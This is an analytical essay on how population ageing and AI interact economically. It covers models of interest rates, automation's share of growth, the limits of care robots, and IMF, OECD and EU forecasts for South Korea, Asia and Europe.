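change in the return = (% rise in supply of assets − % rise in demand for them) / 30

with the changes in logarithms. By 2100, ageing and past increases in inequality raise demand by about 300% of GDP. That is a rise of 39 log points, which alone would lower the return by about 1.3 points.

But if the government kept today's taxes and benefits and borrowed to cover the growing cost of pensions and medical care, its debt would rise by more than 500% of GDP. The value of future profits would fall slightly, so the total supply of assets would rise by about 450% of GDP, or 53 log points. That would raise the return by 1.8 points, for a net increase of about half a point.

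This is only one of the outcomes in the paper, though Benzell and colleagues describe it as a forecast that returns will rise. If the government held its debt at the 2024 level of about 100% of GDP, the interest rate on that debt would fall by nearly one percentage point by 2100. Debt of 250% of GDP would leave the rate unchanged. Either debt level would require permanent tax rises or spending cuts of around 12% of GDP.

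Much of the disagreement is therefore about who pays for old age. In Benzell and colleagues' model, governments raise taxes every year to keep debt constant relative to GDP, so pensions add no new bonds for savers to buy, and returns fall by more than four percentage points. When Auclert and colleagues keep debt constant, they find that returns fall by one percentage point.

Geography explains part of the remaining gap. Auclert and colleagues study the United States and hold foreign demand for US assets at today's level, while Benzell and colleagues include a growing flow of Asian savings. Benzell and colleagues object that world markets, not American budgets, determine the return to capital. But at the US share of world output in their baseline, extra debt of 450% of American GDP would equal about 65% of world output in 2100. Borrowing on that scale would affect world markets, and other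 ageing countries could also borrow heavily.

A fall of more than four points in the return also looks too large compared with the 1.6 points that Auclert and colleagues attribute to demographics over the past 75 years. A smaller fall is more likely if governments pay for old age through taxes, and no fall if they borrow. Auclert and colleagues also find that faster productivity growth, perhaps from AI, would raise interest rates, because it makes companies more valuable and shrinks older generations' savings relative to the economy.

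### Interest rates in 2026

So far in 2026, capital has become more expensive. By July, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds had reached about 2.3%, the highest since April 2025 (杨 2026, *美国实际利率升至逾一年新高*). By August, real yields in several major economies were at their highest in more than a decade (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The American 30-year real yield was above 3%, while expected inflation held steady at about 2.4% (金融界 2026, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*).

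Analysts blamed heavy borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in the year, or 6% of GDP. In Europe, spending on defence, energy and infrastructure mattered more than AI.

In September, Chinn (2026) confirmed in *Is It Real?* that real rates accounted for most of the rise in ten-year yields since February. The nominal ten-year yield reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002 (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). If investors still expected inflation of 2.4%, the real yield was about 2.9%.

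Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth and partly because of the companies' borrowing. They considered inflation and government deficits more important. Inflation expectations held steady in August, which fits poorly with ING's emphasis on inflation, but both accounts give deficits a large role.

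Populations age too slowly to explain a rise over a few months. But the record of 2026 shows that government borrowing and investment can outweigh the savings of an older population, as in Auclert and colleagues' forecast with growing debt. Ageing itself causes part of that borrowing, since Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid already cost about 11% of American GDP.

The same yields suggest that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now, which raises interest rates. In the simplest models, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth adds about a point to the real rate. Thirty-year real yields of 3% are consistent with ordinary growth, and they would be far higher if investors widely expected explosive growth within the next decade or two.

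For AI companies, more expensive capital raises the cost of power and buildings more than the cost of chips. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 7%, the yearly cost of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year rises by about 3%, while the yearly cost of a power station that loses 4% rises by 10%.

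## Whether AI can do the work that ageing societies need

Cheap capital helps an ageing country only if the country can buy machines that do the work of its missing workers. AI has advanced furthest in office tasks, while a country with more old people needs more physical care, such as washing, lifting and feeding. If people still have to do some essential tasks, losing workers can become more costly as machines improve.

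### Why better machines can make workers matter more

Suppose an economy has two essential groups of tasks, one done by machines and one by people, with an elasticity of substitution ε of 0.5. If M is the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, output is

Y = 1 / (0.4/M + 0.6/H)

In this example, output is 1/(0.4/M + 0.6/H), where M is machine work and H is human work. With M and H both at 1, output is 1. If H falls by 20%, output falls by 13%, to 0.87. If machine work is unlimited, the 0.4/M term disappears and output is H/0.6, or 1.67 when H is 1. The same 20% fall in H then cuts output by 20%.

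| Machine work M | Output with H = 1 | Output with H = 0.8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 19% |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 1.33 | 20% |

Better machines more than make up for the lost workers here, since even doubling M leaves output above its starting level. But once machine work is plentiful, output falls in proportion to the workforce, unless people get better at their tasks or machines take over more of those tasks. At ε = 1, the value on which the threshold for explosive growth in the extension of Jones's model is based, the loss would be about 13% in every row.

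Automating more tasks has a large effect because people can then concentrate on the tasks that remain. If machines took over half of the human tasks in the example, each remaining task would have twice as many people, and half as many tasks would hold output back. The 0.6 would fall to a quarter of its value, 0.15, and output with unlimited machine work would be four times as high. To make up for a 20% loss of workers, machines would need to take over only about 11% of the human tasks. If machines took over all the human tasks, H would drop out of the formula and the number of workers would no longer affect output.

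### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, and then to judge decade by decade how far machines had taken them over. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

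Jones and Tonetti combine these shares with official data on output, capital and labour, and set ε at 0.3. Their main equation is

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth is the growth in labour's productivity from everything except automation, including people getting better at their tasks. At ε = 0.3, each 1% of human tasks that machines take over raises labour's productivity by 1.43%, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Automating 1.7% of human tasks a year therefore accounts for slightly more than all of the 2.3% annual growth in labour's productivity, which leaves baseline growth of about −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

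They then consider a case in which machines improved just as fast but took over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42%. Improvements in machines raise TFP only in proportion to that share, so 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

The estimate that automation accounts for 87% of growth is sensitive to its assumptions. It drops to 57% if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.5, it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without automation. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth explains nearly everything. The paper, dated 29 March 2026, warns that its numbers may change, and they already differ from those Jones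 and Tonetti gave in a talk that February. According to Balsinde's summary of the talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they put the machines' advantage at 5 points and automation's share of growth at around half.

Evidence that does not depend on ChatGPT indicates that ε is below 1. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, most of them between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model ε must be lower than those figures.

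With ε this low, even perfect automation of one kind of work brings limited gains. If tasks that earn a share s of income became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider office and other cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise output by just under a fifth at ε = 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple output at 0.75.

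This formula assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If the half of the workforce that did the cognitive work in this example moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, output at ε = 0.3 would rise by about 48% instead. If the workforce had also shrunk by a fifth, output would still be about 42% higher than at the start. AI that can do only office work could therefore help an ageing country substantially, but mostly by freeing people for other work.

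### Growth to 2075, and the population it assumes

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fixed share of output goes to research, so automating production automates research too. They run the model once with machines improving as they have in private business since 1950, and once with the whole economy behaving like the computer industry.

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
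|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.0% in 2020, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% in 2020, about 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Part of the small acceleration in the first run comes from assuming that a drag on productivity, worth 0.6% a year at the start, gradually disappears. The second run begins with growth at twice its usual pace in 2020, which did not happen. A later break would delay the explosion.

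Both runs also depend on which tasks people eventually keep. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people always do 5% of tasks, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten classroom. Infinite automation of everything else would multiply output by 3.6 at ε = 0.3. After that, income per person could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. With a population falling by 1% a year, total output would shrink by 0.5% a year. If machines eventually did everything, growth would explode. In the private-business run, these futures look almost the same for the next 75 years.

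All these results assume that the population grows by 1% a year. In the UN's central projection, even the US population grows only about a quarter as fast to 2100. The assumption matters because Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3, so research effort must grow 3% a year to keep ideas growing at 1%. At the start of the private-business run, 2 of those 3 percentage points come from rising income per person and 1 from population growth. If the population fell by 1% a year, research effort would grow by only 1%, and the growth rate of ideas would decline by about 2% of its value each year.

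The long-run effect depends on the strength of the feedback from output to ideas. If output grows by 1%, the research it pays for eventually raises income per person by Φ%. Jones and Tonetti show that when Φ is below 1 and the population grows at a rate n, income per person ends up growing at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the private-business run Φ is 0.95, so 1% population growth produces 19% growth in income per person, but only after centuries. The formula gives zero growth if the population is constant, and if it shrinks, ideas reach a ceiling, as in Jones's earlier model.

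In the computer-industry run Φ is 2.06, and growth explodes even if the population stays constant. Jones and Tonetti do not try a falling population, but their equations allow a rough calculation. If g is the growth rate of income per person, g itself grows at a rate of about (1 − 1/Φ) × g + n. Starting from 4.2%, it reaches infinity after

T = ln(1 + n / ((1 − 1/Φ) × g)) / n

years. With n at 1% the answer is 38 years, close to the 40 in their simulation. A constant population lengthens the wait to 46 years, and a population falling by 1% a year lengthens it to 62. A decline of more than about 2.2% a year would prevent the explosion. Over the next half-century or so, then, population decline could turn a gradual acceleration into a slowdown, but would only postpone a fast one.

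### Whether people will keep the last tasks for decades

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that automating intelligence could make growth accelerate, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which problem to work on. He adds that dependence on essential links may also make the risks arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also expects the large gains to be delayed.

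*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives to how seriously people take weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, argues for the faster view and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented. They disagree almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030 and reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later. The argument is that once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy instead of people, a low ε no longer ties growth to human labour.

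This is consistent with the formula at the start of the section, in which H disappears when machines take over the last human task. The objection is therefore to the pace of 1.7% a year, not to the theory. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. Automation can go faster in some kinds of work. Anthropic estimates that Claude took over about a quarter of the remaining human-led work in the company's AI research in the six months to August.

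The case is weaker for physical work. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which cover work on computers. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that ordinary engineering will solve the remaining hardware problems. The post also concedes that something may keep machines out of dementia care, but argues that economic growth does not need such tasks.

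That reply is reasonable if the question is whether growth can take off. A country can build chips and power stations without automating its nursing homes, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's formula every task limits all output. But an ageing society needs care even if growth does not depend on it. A shortage of carers could also reduce output indirectly, if people left their jobs to look after their parents.

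### Which industries have the oldest workers

*Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), a bulletin published in September by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), finds that AI and robots can most readily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Industries that employ many people and have older workforces, such as agriculture and health, offer less scope for automation.

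AI could automate more jobs than retiring workers leave empty and still leave some industries short of workers. Suppose finance and health each have 100 workers, and over some period 10 people retire from finance and 30 from health. If AI could do 40 of the finance jobs but only 10 of the health jobs, it would automate 50 jobs while 40 workers retired. Finance would have 30 workers too many and health would be 20 short, unless people moved from finance to health or young workers chose health instead of finance.

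André and Schief's *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD study of individual workers, reaches a similar conclusion. Using data from the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), it finds that exposure to automation by AI is highest among younger workers and falls rapidly with age. When the study also counts jobs in which AI would assist people rather than replace them, exposure is highest in the middle of working life. That pattern weakens after accounting for education, occupation and country, so it partly reflects the jobs that people of different ages hold. Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not what employers have used it for.

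Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on industrial robots does not conflict with this. Those robots replace factory workers, while much of what AI does is office work, so a country can have too few welders and too many bank clerks at the same time.

Agriculture is the more doubtful of the two examples. Mechanisation has been very successful in American farming, where Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP has grown 3.3% a year since 1950, almost three times the rate for private business as a whole. Much of the remaining farm work is probably work that machines do badly, but on a great deal of land farmers have not yet adopted machines that already exist. The obstacle there is Zeira's condition, under which low wages make a machine unprofitable, and AI would not remove it.

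The mismatch could be even wider between countries. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October that AI could help make up for Asia's shrinking workforces as long as its use spreads evenly across the region (AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026)).

### How much care an ageing country will need

The old-age dependency ratio, the number of older people per 100 of working age, gives a rough measure of future demand for care. The UN's medium projection puts it at 52 for OECD countries in 2060, almost three times its 1980 level, and above 70 in some countries. Weil gives euro-area ratios of 35 for 2019 and 57 for 2050. If each older person needed as much care as now, the share of working-age adults in care jobs would have to rise by 63% over that period, for example from 4% to 6.5%.

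Counting everyone over 65 is a crude way to measure need. The economist Andrew Scott, quoted in a Financial Times article reposted by Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews (2026), objects to lumping all these people together as a burden on the economy. People in many ageing countries can expect good health at least until their seventies, and some could work for longer. But the very old need the most care, and their share of the older population is growing.

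An increase of 2.5 care workers per 100 workers is manageable on its own. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 in every 100 workers are new each year. Over three decades, care would have to attract about 7 of every 100 newcomers instead of 4, assuming that they stayed. Young people no longer needed in offices because of AI could fill all the extra jobs, without any robots. However, care would have to offer them enough to take the job, and the number of newcomers is falling.

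Care would also become relatively more expensive. Carers would help no more people wash and dress in an hour than before, but their pay would rise with wages elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects any task that people still do while machines transform the rest. If AI doubled wages, an hour of care that costs $25 would cost $50. Workers could afford it as easily as before, but a pensioner whose income rose only with consumer prices could buy half as many hours.

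### What robots can do in homes

Care technology is already in use, mostly to supplement human carers. Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews reports that Shropshire in England and 11 other local authorities use a system called Genie Connect, and that a co-founder of the company that owns it expects robots to accompany carers. By this account, even the industry is offering to help each carer do more, which raises H in the formula at the start of the section but does not remove it. If a robot saved each carer an hour in every eight, seven carers could do the work of eight, which would cover about a third of the 63% increase.

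Replacing carers would take a general-purpose robot that can cope with any home, and the best test so far shows that robots are still far from this. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the same model without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The difference suggests that more data could bring rapid improvement, as Bayesian Investor expects.

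A robot that succeeds 56% of the time would finish five tasks in a row only about once in 18 attempts, if its failures were independent. To finish ten in a row 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each task 99% of the time. Figure's trials also involved towels and beds. Lifting a frail person out of bed is harder, and a failure could injure someone.

The company 1X sells a humanoid home robot, NEO, for $20,000, but it still relies on an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026). Spread over five years, the price is $4,000 a year, far less than a carer's wage, but the operator's wage adds to that. A robot with its own full-time operator saves no labour, although the operator could live in a country with plenty of young workers. An ageing country would then get some of the benefit of immigration without the migrants. Robots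 would save labour if one operator could supervise several at once, and four robots per operator would cut the labour by three quarters.

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That was about 45% above the average of the first two quarters and brought the year's total above 38,000. A full year at the third-quarter pace would produce 64,000 robots. If the American workforce shrank by 1% a year, it would lose 1.65 million people annually, and that worldwide output would replace only about 4% of them even if each robot did one person's full job. Shipments would have to double almost five times to match the loss, which would take until about 2031 if they doubled every year. Most of the recent growth has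 come from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot's mistakes have minor consequences.

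## Which comes first, and what official forecasts assume

The effect of a shrinking workforce depends on when it shrinks, because a robot that cannot lift a patient safely in 2026 may be able to by 2040. In some countries the decline has already begun. South Korea's working-age population peaked in 2018 and fell by 0.5% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to the IMF, which expects it to be 30% smaller by 2050. That is a fall of 1.4% a year, almost three times the recent pace. UN projections, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in October 2026, show Japan losing 25 to 30% over the same period and Northeast Asia as a whole losing more than 200 million people of working age.

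Total output holds up for longer. Slides from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, cite the OECD's 2025 projection that South Korea's potential growth, the pace its economy can sustain without overheating, will fall below 1% by 2041 and below zero by 2058.

### The dates side by side

Leaders of AI companies expect machines to match human thinking much sooner than that. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. Legg's term is less demanding and means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. Both men have firsthand knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest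 in optimism about it.

| Year | Population and output | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | South Korea's working-age population peaks | |
| 2027 | | Minimal AGI by the end of the year, 65% likely (Legg) |
| 2028–29 | | AGI (Hassabis) |
| 2029 | EU population peaks | |
| About 2030 | | Robots that do general work as well as a typical person (Bayesian Investor) |
| 2050 | South Korea's working-age population is 30% smaller | |
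| 2056 | World population peaks (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) | |
| 2058 | South Korea's potential growth turns negative (OECD) | |
| 2084 | World population peaks (UN) | |

None of the AI dates is a growth forecast, and economists who have forecast growth expect much less change. Those in the long-run survey that Davidson consulted expected growth per person of about 2.1% a year to 2100, though nobody asked them about AI. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 on Jones and Tonetti's slower path.

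The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* that AI will arrive long before depopulation matters. He writes that "2100 is not a real year", because AI or genetic engineering for intelligence will probably have transformed the world by then. He puts the chance that neither does at 5 to 10%. If either does, population forecasts for 2100 would not apply.

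Alexander also makes an argument that does not depend on AI. If ideas get so much harder to find that science in 2100 runs at 10% of its present pace, a population 30% smaller would lower that only to 7%. Jones's equations give a similar result. With β at 3 and initial growth of 1%, income growth after a century is 0.25% a year if the population stays constant and 0.20% if it has fallen by 30%. Most of the slowdown comes from the end of population growth, so it would begin well before the world's population peaked.

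The essay is weaker where it claims that people cannot sensibly fear both labour shortages and mass technological unemployment at once. Based on the BIS's evidence, AI could leave finance with too many workers while health care has too few.

Hanson starts from the same falling birth rates but expects AI to have little time to spare. He estimates that the world has 58 to 92 years' worth of innovation left, and he calls reaching human-level AI in that time "quite a challenge". He and Hassabis disagree about AI far more than about population. If AGI took thirty years instead of the three Hassabis expects, it would arrive in 2056, when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak, and Hanson's decline would only be starting. AI would miss even the 58-year deadline only if it took about twenty times as long as Hassabis expects. The share of Anthropic's research work that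 Claude leads has risen rapidly this year, which also makes a delay that long hard to believe.

For the world as a whole, AI will probably come before population decline. The populations of South Korea and Japan are already shrinking, and AGI would still have to spread through factories, hospitals and homes. If it arrived in 2029 and took 20 years to spread, South Korea would lose more than a quarter of its working-age population over those 20 years.

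### How much extra productivity offsets decline

If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, output per worker has to grow one percentage point faster to keep total output growing at its old rate. In the long run, TFP growth has to rise by only about two thirds of a point, because higher TFP also leads firms to invest in more machines.

The UN expects South Korea's population to fall from 51.7 million in 2024 to 22.0 million in 2100. The annual rate of decline is

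ln(51.7 / 22.0) / 76 = 0.0112

or 1.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The euro-area row uses the dependency ratios that Weil cites and assumes that the number of adults stays the same.

| | Total decline | Decline per year | Extra TFP growth that offsets it, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, population, 2024–2100 | 57% | 1.1% | 0.75 |
| South Korea, working-age population, 2025–50 | 30% | 1.4% | 0.95 |
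| China, population, 2024–2100 | 55% | 1.05% | 0.70 |
| Euro area, working-age population, 2019–50 | 14% | 0.5% | 0.3 |

South Korea would need extra growth in total factor productivity equal to 60 to 80% of the average rate in American private business since 1950, which is 1.2% a year.

Explosive growth, meaning a rise from 3% a year to 30%, would take 27 extra percentage points, about 24 times the 1.1 points of growth in output per worker that South Korea needs to offset its decline. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up for South Korea's entire decline to 2100 in a little over three years. An AI that added one point to annual growth would solve most of South Korea's problem, but it would be almost no evidence about whether explosive growth is possible.

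### What AI is expected to add

Early estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by more than a factor of ten. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Bank of Korea and IMF staff, collects several ten-year estimates for American total factor productivity. Briggs and Kodnani (2023) expected a gain of 9.2%, or about 0.9 points a year. An IMF team (2024) expected 1.3 to 3.9%, or about 0.1 to 0.4 points a year, and Acemoglu (2024) expected 0.53 to 0.66%, or about 0.06 points a year. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, assuming AI would raise productivity as electricity and computers had.

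If South Korea gained as much as these estimates suggest for the United States, the gains in the two highest would offset most or all of its decline, and the gain in Acemoglu's would offset less than a tenth. Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take on 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years, at an average cost saving of 14.4%, and multiplied the two figures. To add the 0.75 points a year that South Korea needs, AI would have to take on about half of the economy's work at that saving, or about a quarter at twice the saving.

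These figures are out of date. They rest on what AI could do in 2023 or on comparisons with older technologies, and AI in 2026 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' more recent survey expected a gain of just under half a percentage point a year, which would provide about two fifths of the 1.1 points of annual growth in output per worker that South Korea needs.

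AI's measured effects on productivity in South Korea were small before generative AI. Chang and colleagues followed Korean firms from 2017 to 2022, as the share using AI rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. AI had no significant effect on productivity across all firms, but it raised productivity in larger, more mature ones.

### The IMF on Asia

The IMF considers ageing and AI together. In the magazine article *Asia's New Growth Challenge* (2026), Srinivasan, who directs its Asia and Pacific Department, expects a shrinking population to take about 0.3 percentage points a year off Asia's growth by 2050, while AI and related technologies could add 0.2 to 1 point. The low end of that range would offset about two-thirds of the loss from population decline, and the high end would be about three times as large as the loss.

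*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) contains the analysis behind such figures. It models economies too small to affect world interest rates and follows households as they age. In the model, AI is a way of producing goods that uses more capital and skilled labour. In the three scenarios, capital's share of income rises 2, 5 or 10 times as fast as it has in the United States. The first is fairly easy to reach, according to Guancha, while the paper treats the last as an extreme upper limit. With AI, modelled annual growth is about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points higher in its emerging ones.

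Even the extreme scenario adds only about a point a year. The scenarios differ in how fast production comes to rely on capital, not in how fast research advances. They omit the feedback from AI to new ideas that drives the takeoff in the models of Davidson and colleagues. The world model of Benzell and colleagues omits it too.

Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October that ageing countries that capture these gains would "more than offset the demographic pressure", as AsiaOne reported. That holds at the upper end of the range but not across all of it. If Japan and South Korea lose 25 to 30% of their working-age people by 2050, and workers there earn 50 to 60% of income, the two countries would lose 0.6 to 0.9 points of annual growth. A full point from AI would cover that loss, but half a point would not.

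In Che and colleagues' model, emerging economies adopt AI later, and at first they grow more slowly because investment elsewhere raises the cost of capital. Srinivasan said at the same event that reforms to skills and productivity could bring adoption forward "by a decade or more". The Asian Development Bank is more cautious, estimating total productivity gains from AI in developing Asia at 0.2 to 6.9%, TechNode Global reports. At the IMF's rates, the gain over 25 years would be 5 to 22%.

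In these scenarios, older people within each country gain more than younger people. A 65-year-old has savings that earn more when firms rush to build data centres, whereas a 25-year-old has to wait for wages to rise. Faster progress widens the gap. An ageing country could therefore use AI to maintain its output, but much of the gain could go to people who have already retired.

### South Korea's numbers

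Chang and colleagues estimate that ageing alone would lower South Korea's output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. They hold the employment rate of each age group and sex constant and account for older people working shorter hours. With workers earning 51.7% of income, that loss means the amount of labour falls by about 29%.

They then add AI, which can replace workers in some tasks, help them in others, or make the whole economy more productive. AI replaces workers in all three scenarios. The last column combines each gain with the loss from ageing.

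| What AI does besides replacing workers | Gain in TFP | Gain in output | Output in 2050 after ageing and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps workers in some jobs | 1.1% | 8.4% | −9.5% |
| Raises productivity generally | 2.1% | 4.2% | −13% |
| Both | 3.2% | 12.6% | −6% |

In every case output ends up lower than it would be without ageing or AI. Output also rises by much more than TFP, so most of the gain has to come from extra capital or extra work. Extra capital depends on capital staying affordable, and extra work by older people is uncertain. Among Koreans who lost the kind of job that AI helps with, 35% of older workers found a similar one within a year, compared with 43% of prime-age workers.

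A gain of 12.6% over 27 years is 0.44 points a year. *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn't Have to Be Economic Destiny* (Anand, Noureldin and colleagues, 2025), by IMF staff, gives the same figure as its upper limit. It concludes that AI could more than offset the drag from ageing only in combination with higher employment and a better allocation of capital and workers among firms. The IMF's best case for South Korea in early 2025 was slightly below its worst case for advanced Asia in 2026. The models differ, so the change is not purely a revision, but the newer work is clearly more optimistic about AI.

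The IMF's *As Korea Ages, Fiscal Reforms Can Help Safeguard Government Finances* (2026) projects that South Korean government debt, now below 50% of GDP, could reach 90 to 130% by 2050. The baseline includes the slower growth that ageing causes but no measures to offset it.

A lasting boost to growth from AI would delay the shrinking of South Korea's economy. In the OECD's projection, annual growth falls by one percentage point over the 17 years from 2041 to 2058. At that pace, if the projection doesn't already include the gain from AI, an extra 0.44 points of growth would delay the start of the shrinkage by about seven years, and a full point would delay it until about 2075.

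### Europe's forecasts

The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* (2023), the basis for long-term pension and health budgets in the EU, projects fairly stable potential growth of almost 1.5% a year, much less than in previous decades. The risk it identifies is that total factor productivity could grow more slowly than it assumes, especially in the medium term. Its central projection does not include a jump in growth from AI.

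Pinkus and Kirkegaard (2025), writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel in *The macroeconomic impact of ageing, EU immigration policy and pension expenditures*, are more pessimistic. They expect potential growth to fall because the labour force is shrinking and TFP growth is likely to slow, and they see high immigration as in effect the only way left to soften the economic effects of ageing. Yet Europe's population decline is easier to offset than South Korea's. According to eNCA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline*, the EU's population will fall from 453 million in 2029 to 399 million in 2100, or by less than 0.2% a year. In the decades to 2050, when the working-age population falls faster, the euro area needs about 0.3 extra percentage points of TFP growth a year, within the range that the IMF team gave for the United States in 2024.

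None of these official forecasts includes rapid acceleration, but the forecasters may not have ruled it out. A central forecast describes the most likely path, and a small chance of a takeoff hardly changes it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an economy grows by 1.5% a year for a decade and a 10% chance that it grows by 30% a year. The most likely outcome is an economy 1.16 times its present size, while the average over both outcomes is 2.4 times. A finance ministry that has to pay pensions in either case has good reason to plan on the most likely outcome, even though it is a poor guide to how large the economy might become.

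### Whether decline slows AI itself

Falling births will not leave AI short of researchers soon, because the field is small. If 200,000 people worldwide did advanced AI research and their careers lasted 30 years, the field would need fewer than 7,000 newcomers a year. South Korea alone had 230,000 births in 2023, one of the lowest annual totals in its history. Education, pay and immigration rules limit the supply of researchers far more than the number of births does, and AI companies can recruit across borders. Barring foreign researchers could slow a country's laboratories within a few years, whereas a fall in births takes more than 20 years to affect them.

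AI also does a growing part of the work, and in Tadepalli's model even slow automation makes up for a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year.

Chip factories are harder to move than researchers, and some of the most important are in countries that are ageing fast. South Korea has about a fifth of the world's semiconductor sales, according to Chang and colleagues, who cite industry forecasts that AI will help double global sales to $1 trillion by 2030. At the pace the IMF projects to 2050, the country's working-age population would fall by about 7% in the five years to 2030. Korean factories already have more robots per worker than those in any other country, which should reduce the effect of losing workers. If the forecasts are right, chip companies will be short of workers mainly because they want to expand so quickly, and they will be looking for engineers while other Korean industries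 are also losing workers.
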